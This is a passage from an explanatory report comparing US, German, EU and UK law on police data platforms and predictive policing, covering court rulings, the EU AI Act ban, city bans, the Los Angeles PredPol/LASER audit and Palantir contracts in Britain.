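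Legislation leaves much of data brokers' sale of personal data to police unrestricted. A 1986 federal law restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it does not cover most data brokers. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for many government purchases of such data, but the bill died in the Senate. Montana restricted these purchases in 2025.

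### Searching records that police already hold

American law gives the least guidance on the searches that data platforms are built for. Once police have obtained a record lawfully, courts usually do not treat looking at it again as a new search. A few judges have questioned this when the record is a large collection of private data.

In *United States v. Ganias*, investigators copied an accountant's computers in 2003 under a warrant about his clients. They kept files the warrant did not cover and, more than two years later, obtained a new warrant to search them for evidence of his own tax evasion. An appeals panel ruled in 2014 that keeping the files for so long was unconstitutional. The full court set that ruling aside in 2016 and upheld his conviction because the agents had acted in good faith. It did not decide whether keeping the files was constitutional.

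A trial judge in New York went further in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, published in January 2025. She held that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before looking for a US resident's messages among communications that intelligence agencies had already collected. Kagan's point about picking extracts from a vast database also supports requiring a warrant to search stored copies of phones. It is much less useful to someone whose name comes up in old crime reports and stop records, which officers wrote themselves.

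### Germany's limits on analysis

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) deals directly with police platforms. The state of Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham in 2017, renamed it hessenDATA, and passed a law authorising it in 2018. By December 2022, 2,099 people had access and police were using it in about 14,000 cases a year. It drew automatically on three police databases, and police also used it to analyse tower dumps and the contents of seized phones. Hesse argued that police could miss signs of serious crime when records were scattered, and cited the failure to share information about a series of murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group. Hamburg had copied the law but never used it.

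The judges accepted that police may analyse data automatically to prevent serious crime. They also held that such analysis intrudes on informational self-determination, a person's constitutional right to control information about themselves. They identified two sources of the intrusion.

Police may use data they have collected to follow up a lead within the same task. They may generally use it for another purpose only if the constitution would allow them to collect it again, by similarly intrusive means, for that purpose. This test is called hypothetical re-collection. For instance, police could not use messages from a wiretap in a murder case to look for leads on shoplifting.

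The other source is the new knowledge that analysis creates. Software can combine harmless-looking entries into a profile of someone's movements, habits and relationships. The rules on reuse date from a time when officers read files by hand, and most people were protected because officers had too little time to examine them this closely. Software removes that protection, so the judges required an additional justification, which becomes stricter as the analysis becomes more intrusive.

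| Type of analysis | What police need to justify it |
|---|---|
| Serious intrusion, such as open-ended searches of unlimited data or scores for how dangerous a person is | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life or liberty |
| Less serious intrusion, with data and methods limited by law | An identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or the protection of a particularly weighty interest without such a danger |
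| No separate intrusion, such as finding dangerous places without producing personal information | Compliance with the rules on reuse |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts that point to a type of incident, a foreseeable time and particular people. General experience is not enough. A map of burglary hot spots could therefore fall in the bottom row, and Chicago's scores would belong in the top one.

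The laws in Hesse and Hamburg placed almost no limits on the data or the methods police could use, so they had to meet the strictest standard, and they failed. The databases included witnesses, people who had reported crimes and people involved in traffic accidents. Hesse's interior ministry told the court that nobody in its case files was "uninvolved" in the police sense. A single tower dump produced about 100,000 pieces of data, and two years of dumps were accessible in Hesse. Police were not labelling records by origin, so they had no reliable way to filter out the most sensitive ones. The states replied that they did not use their powers fully, but the judges assessed what the laws permitted.

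The court struck down the power to analyse data as a precaution against future crimes. Hesse had used that power in about 12,000 of its 14,000 cases a year. The court left in place the power to analyse data in response to a danger, because the complainants had not properly challenged it. Hamburg's provision became void at once. Hesse could keep using its version until the end of September 2023, but only under strict conditions, including a written justification for every case.

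German governments responded by keeping the software and writing more detailed laws for it. Bavaria's interior minister promised on the day of the judgment to create a legal basis for VeRA, the state's new analysis system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023), and Bavaria passed one in 2024. Hesse rewrote its law in 2023, and Baden-Württemberg authorised automated analysis in 2025. Federal ministers have also proposed such powers for the national police. Civil liberties lawyers have challenged some of the state laws, arguing that the laws still let police search the data of too many uninvolved people.

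### Necessity and proportionality in the EU and UK

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK as well as EU members, protects private life, so European judges do not have to decide whether looking through a database is a "search". Keeping a record can interfere with private life even if nobody opens it. A government may interfere only if the law clearly allows it and the interference is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

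In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights applied this to two people who had been arrested but never convicted: an 11-year-old boy who was later acquitted and a man whose case prosecutors dropped. Police in England kept their fingerprints and DNA indefinitely. The court ruled unanimously that this blanket policy was disproportionate. Phone data is different evidence from a DNA sample, but a policy of keeping every copy of it indefinitely would face the same objection.

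The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims and witnesses. Police may reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if the law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate. The UK copied much of this into its Data Protection Act 2018. These rules cover combining records, which the Fourth Amendment mostly does not, but they are less precise than the German scale, so two police forces could apply them to the same search and reach different answers.

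The EU's Court of Justice set firmer rules for phones in October 2024, in a case from Landeck, Austria. Police had tried to unlock a man's phone after customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel addressed to him. The court ruled that police may search phones for less serious crimes too, because limiting searches to serious crime would let too many offences go unsolved. But national law must define when police may search a phone, and a court or independent authority must approve access beforehand except in urgent cases. Police must also tell the owner once doing so would no longer harm the investigation.

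That judgment does not bind the UK, where police can usually examine a suspect's lawfully seized phone without asking a judge, whereas American police have needed a warrant to search an arrested person's phone since *Riley v. California* (2014), which is unrelated to the plate-reader case. Under a 2022 law, British police need the owner's agreement to examine a victim's or witness's phone. They must also have a reasonable line of enquiry and consider whether they could get the information another way.

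The EU directive bars police from using software alone to make decisions that seriously affect someone, unless the law permits it and provides safeguards, including human intervention. The rule doesn't cover most police tools because an officer acts on the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. The case concerned general data protection law, but similar reasoning could apply to police scores that officers routinely follow. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead allows more fully automated decisions, as long as safeguards apply.

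### One search under each system

Suppose a police force has kept copies of the data from 2,000 phones whose owners it never charged with a crime. A detective investigating a drug dealer enters the dealer's number, and the software lists every phone that contains it.

In the United States, the force would need to have copied each phone lawfully, usually with a warrant or the owner's consent. Courts have not settled whether it needs another warrant to search the old copies. The dealer probably could not challenge the search on that ground, because a defendant cannot exclude evidence by asserting someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, a rule that Alito cites in his *Chatrie* dissent. The phones' owners could object, but they are not on trial and may never learn of the search.

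In Germany, the search would interfere with the rights of all 2,000 owners, and police would need a statute that permits it. Looking up one known number is fairly close to simple matching, which the constitutional court considers less intrusive. If the software also mapped everyone's relationships and suggested new suspects, police might need to show a danger to someone's life or liberty, which ordinary drug dealing may not present. Elsewhere in the EU, the Landeck ruling requires approval before police first open a phone but did not address later searches of a stored copy.

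A British force could run the search without asking a judge, but it would have to be able to justify both the search and its decision to keep the phones' contents. Greater Manchester Police told one woman she would face no charges, then used her messages in another activist's case. She could argue that the police had no good reason to keep her data. They could reply that the messages were relevant to a live prosecution. That would be a reasonable defence of keeping those messages, but not everything else on her phone.

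## What rules and checks govern these tools, and do they work?

Even when privacy law lets police hold and search records, other rules may stop them from using a particular tool on those records. Legislators can ban a tool, auditors can inspect it, a mayor can refuse to fund it, and an officer can reject its recommendations.

### What the EU has banned

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling or using an AI system to predict the risk that someone will commit a crime, if the prediction is based solely on profiling that person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's behaviour, finances, movements or similar matters. The Act's examples of characteristics include nationality, place of birth, debts and type of car.

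Most cases depend on the word "solely". Police may still use software to support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give an example of a prohibited use and a permitted one. Police may not predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status alone. They may use software that combines crime maps with plate-reader data to investigate two people suspected of planning an armed robbery, if they already have evidence that the suspects discussed buying weapons in dark-web chat groups.

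Other information can also take a system outside the ban, but it must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a force cannot avoid the ban by adding a token detail. It is arguable whether the ban covers lists built on criminal records, such as Chicago's. An old arrest is a verifiable fact, but it is not evidence of a new crime, which suggests that the ban would cover such a list. But the Commission accepts tools that use criminal histories to help judges and prison authorities decide on bail or early release. A police force could argue that its list is similar, although most people on it would not be facing a charge or serving a sentence.

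The ban also covers only predictions of offending, so it would not have covered the 2013 version of Chicago's list, which predicted who would be murdered, even though detectives may have searched the list for suspects. LASER's original points system would probably fall outside the ban too, because adding up points by fixed rules hardly counts as artificial intelligence.

Place-based forecasts fall outside the ban because they do not assess a particular person. But if police add the risk score of someone's street to a profile of that person, the Commission treats the system as person-based, and the ban may apply. This follows from the rule's purpose, which is to have authorities judge people on their actual behaviour. The rule does not protect residents of a neighbourhood that a forecast keeps selecting because police have searched it before.

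Nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will apply the ban. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. Regulators gained the power to enforce the ban in August 2025, but none had announced any action about a year after the ban took effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### Duties that start in December 2027

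The AI Act permits some other police systems but classifies them as high-risk. Police and suppliers will have to manage these systems' risks, check the quality of their data and have trained people oversee them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for police systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

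Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless someone significantly changes a system's design before then. A police force that introduced a risk score in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

The table shows how the European Commission treats several kinds of tool. The high-risk column relies on separate guidance, which was still a draft in May 2026, according to *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

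| Tool | Banned? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, car and marital status | Yes | Does not arise |
| Assesses the risk that a convicted prisoner will reoffend | No | Yes |
| Assesses someone's risk of becoming a victim of domestic violence | No | Yes |
| Maps where and when burglaries are likely | No | No |
| Reads number plates to find particular vehicles | No | No |

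A European city could therefore buy software like PredPol without meeting the Act's requirements on data quality or human oversight. The European Commission acknowledges in the draft that plate readers may create a risk of excessive surveillance if police later use the data to reconstruct people's journeys. Data protection law would still apply to the journey data, but a burglary map may contain no personal data and so fall outside that law.

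### City bans in the United States

Santa Cruz's council voted unanimously in June 2020 to ban predictive policing (Los Angeles Times, *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*, 2020). The police had already dropped the software in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief, according to KQED. Mills supported the ban, saying that predictive policing had put officers in conflict with communities.

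Under the ordinance, the council can still approve a predictive tool by resolution if it finds that the technology and its data meet "scientifically validated and peer-reviewed research" and that the tool protects civil rights, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2020). The NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out* nevertheless describes the ban as permanent. SCL's *Californian city could be the first USA municipality to ban predictive policing* (2020) reports that PredPol supported the ordinance because of this exception and said it was ready to meet the conditions.

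New Orleans followed in December 2020 and Oakland in January 2021. Oakland had never deployed PredPol, so its ban was also a precaution. It is unclear how well the three bans have held up since. A council can repeal a ban, and a ban can also lose much of its force if forecasting comes as part of a broader product.

Oakland has partly addressed this problem. EFF reports that the city put its ban in a broader law that requires police to get permission before they obtain any surveillance technology. A company therefore gains little by renaming its product.

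### The Los Angeles audit

Los Angeles police had used PredPol and LASER for about seven years when the city's Police Commission ordered a review in August 2018. The commission's Office of the Inspector General tried to compare the time officers spent in predicted areas with changes in crime, but found that the department did not have reliable figures for that time.

Two computer systems tracked patrols of PredPol's boxes. Palantir's relied on codes that officers entered when they arrived and left, while PredPol's used GPS locations from police cars. In 2018, Palantir's system recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area and PredPol's recorded 901. In Harbor, Palantir's recorded 9 hours and PredPol's recorded 373. The inspectors could not reconcile the two sets of records, so they abandoned plans to compare patrols and crime by area or quarter.

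Satellite tracking had its own faults. The box with the most visits in January 2019 (458) contained a police building. PredPol's system also recorded five visits of more than ten hours each, but the officers' logs showed they had been responding to calls and doing other work in the surrounding areas.

The records for LASER's target zones were no better. They showed 138,498 hours of police presence in 2018, but 51% of those hours came from empty parked cars. The department argued that a parked police car can deter crime, which is reasonable if the car is outside a row of shops. But three of the zones included police buildings, and cars parked there may have accounted for up to a third of all the hours.

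Violent crime fell by 5% in the zones between 2017 and 2018 and by 4% outside them. Quarterly changes in violent crime did not track changes in patrol time. Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, violent crime fell by 2% in the first quarter of 2018, when patrol time rose by 23%, and by 9% in the last quarter, when patrol time fell by 17%. The inspectors warned against drawing strong conclusions because they could not separate LASER's effect from other influences on crime.

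LASER's offender database listed 637 people but did not record when the police had added or removed them. For about half of the updates, the inspectors could not tell whether LASER had prompted the police activity or an analyst had noted an unrelated arrest or stop. The database did not record race, so the inspectors looked it up for the active names. About 53% were Latino and 31% Black, close to those groups' shares of arrests for violent crime. This similarity suggests that the list did not add much to the disparity in arrests, but it cannot show whether the arrests were fair.

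The audit did establish that police cars made 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019, and that about 74% lasted less than a minute. Most were probably officers driving through. Visits this short make it less likely that the software flooded neighbourhoods with police or prevented much crime.

The inspectors also read the bulletins that analysts wrote about people on LASER's list and found a legal problem that crime statistics would not have revealed. City lawyers had approved a warning that being on the list was not grounds for a stop. One police area instead told officers to stop the person, and in later versions to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

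The audit led to changes even though it could not measure the programmes' effects. Within a month, the police chief, Michel Moore, told the commission that he would scrap the offender list, according to Police Magazine (2019). That October he announced changes to PredPol but defended location-based strategies, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. The department dropped PredPol the following year. Better records from the start could have supported an earlier decision and might have shown whether any part of the programmes was worth keeping.

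### Bedfordshire's impact assessments

An impact assessment is supposed to identify such problems before police start using a system. Bedfordshire Police wrote an equality assessment for Nectar before signing a contract with Palantir. But according to Computer Weekly, the assessment covered only the staff who would use the platform and did not mention the people whose records it would search.

Those people face the more serious risks. The force could have asked, for example, whether Nectar wrongly links records more often for ethnic groups in which many people share a surname. It could also have checked whether groups that officers stop more often would appear in more searches.

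The force was more candid about privacy. In its memos, it acknowledged a "medium risk" of disproportionate or unnecessary processing and conceded that the volume of personal data may be "excessive". It went ahead with the pilot without having fully dealt with these risks. Under British data protection law, police must consult the Information Commissioner before they start if their assessment finds a high risk, but if they rate the risk "medium", the force that wants the system decides whether to proceed.

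Outside scrutiny of the pilot is also weaker than it could be, because Accenture, the consultancy auditing part of it, could profit if more forces adopt Nectar. Accenture has a global partnership with Palantir and has bought a company that helps organisations install Palantir's software. Neither Accenture nor the police answered Computer Weekly's questions about this. Bedfordshire Police also has an internal evaluation and an ethics panel of police officials and academics.

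Colbert and Chowdhury report that London's Metropolitan Police had not completed an ethical review when it assessed the Palantir software that monitors its staff. The force was still examining whether the data processing was necessary and developing its criteria for judging accuracy and bias.

These documents have been most useful to outsiders. Journalists obtained several and could show that the police knew about risks they had not resolved. But a force that expects publication may write more cautiously, and disclosure after the fact does not give anyone the power to stop a project.

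### London's blocked contract

The London mayor's office must approve large Metropolitan Police contracts. In 2026 the force was negotiating a deal worth up to £50 million for Palantir software to automate intelligence analysis in criminal investigations. In May the deputy mayor for policing, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, withheld approval.

The London mayor's office objected that the Metropolitan Police had not adequately tested the market for its proposed contract with Palantir, according to Police Professional's *London mayor blocks proposed MPS contract with Palantir* (2026). It accused the force of a "clear and serious breach" of procurement rules (Midlane, *Sadiq Khan Blocks £50m Palantir AI Deal With Met Police*, 2026) and said the proposal had not demonstrated value for money. A spokesperson for the mayor, Sadiq Khan, said Londoners wanted public money to go only to companies that "share the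 values of our city".

The police called the technology "crucial" and warned that losing it could mean fewer officers, according to the Morning Star's *Sadiq Khan blocks the Met's £50m Palantir deal* (2026). If the software could do the work of many analysts, blocking the deal may limit what the force can do. But the force would have been better able to prove this if it had compared several suppliers.

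The formal grounds were about money and procedure, not accuracy, bias or privacy. The force could meet the main objections by holding a proper competition and choosing Palantir again at a better price, without testing how the software affects the people in its records.

The force also still uses Palantir to monitor its own staff. Colbert and Chowdhury found that it had signed that contract for £489,999, just below the £500,000 threshold for review by the mayor's office. Palantir extended the contract for two weeks at no charge, and the force then extended it for another 12 months for £1.9 million. The original price may be a coincidence, but a force can easily avoid review if the threshold applies only to the first contract.

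Small pilots can grow elsewhere too. Bedfordshire Police disclosed a Palantir contract worth £750,000, but its spending records show payments of at least £2.9 million. Spending controls can also miss a tool if the supplier gives it away. Los Angeles police, for example, were paying nothing for PredPol by the 2019 audit.

### Does a person in the loop catch mistakes?

Police forces often promise that a person will check the software's output before anyone acts on it. The main danger is that this reviewer will show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence should raise doubts. For high-risk systems, the European Commission expects reviewers to have the training to recognise this bias and the authority to intervene or stop using the system. The EU's Court of Justice set a similar standard for air passenger data in 2022, when it required staff to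 check each match individually against objective criteria.

Germany's passenger checks show that human review can work. Staff rejected more than 99% of the software's early matches with wanted lists. Their job was to check matches, and they only had to decide whether a booking and a police notice referred to the same person.

Other checks were much weaker. No Arabic-speaking officer read the mistranslated Facebook post before Israeli police made an arrest, and Deputy Babb barely knew the source of the tip about Alek Schott. Officers do not always defer to software. Police in Plainfield ignored PredPol's forecasts, but ignoring software altogether does not correct its mistakes.

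Two police forces could both truthfully say that a person had confirmed every result but have very different accuracy, depending on their reviewers. In a hypothetical example, software flags 1,000 people and is right about 100 of them. A careful reviewer rejects 90% of the wrong flags and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones. That leaves 90 right flags and 90 wrong ones, so half are correct. A deferential reviewer keeps all the right flags but rejects only 20% of the wrong ones. That leaves 100 right and 720 wrong, so about 12% are correct, compared with 10% for the software alone.

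The careful reviewer has also lost ten people whom the software identified correctly, which would be a serious cost if they were abused children.

Police could measure how well reviewers catch errors by mixing flags known to be wrong into their work and counting how many the reviewers reject. Reviewers would need access to the original records and enough time to read them.

### What to test before police rely on a tool

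A useful test would first compare the tool with the simplest alternative. For a forecast, that is a count of the past year's crimes in each area, a comparison the Los Angeles trial left out. The force should report how many crimes each method predicts and how many of its predictions are not followed by a crime. To test a data platform, staff could run it on old cases in which they already know which records belong together, then count the wrong links and the missed ones.

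The force should break down these errors by race, age and neighbourhood. Where it can, it should check the results against victim surveys or hospital records rather than arrests. It then needs to test how officers use the results, whom they stop and whether victims become safer, ideally by giving the tool to teams in random order.

The force also has to decide what to record, and how, before the trial begins. Los Angeles needed a reliable way to log patrols and to record when and why it added each name to its list. Someone outside the force and the supplier should hold the results, and the force should state in advance what result would lead it to stop. Otherwise it can extend a disappointing pilot in the hope of better figures.

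Police object that such requirements delay tools that help victims. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, has warned that public procurement policy limits how well the police can use new technology. Nectar is said to help police warn abuse victims and find children at risk. If that is even partly true, a year's delay could leave some people in danger.

This is a good argument against requiring years of research before any use, but a much weaker one against testing. The silent trial of PredPol in Kent covered only 58 days. A force can also test a platform on closed cases without withholding help from anyone, or start using it for urgent work such as child protection while testing riskier uses.

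A tool that does not work can also harm victims. The European Commission classifies domestic violence risk assessments as high-risk partly because a flawed one can leave victims vulnerable to further abuse. If software wrongly rates a woman's danger as low, officers may protect her less than they would have without it.
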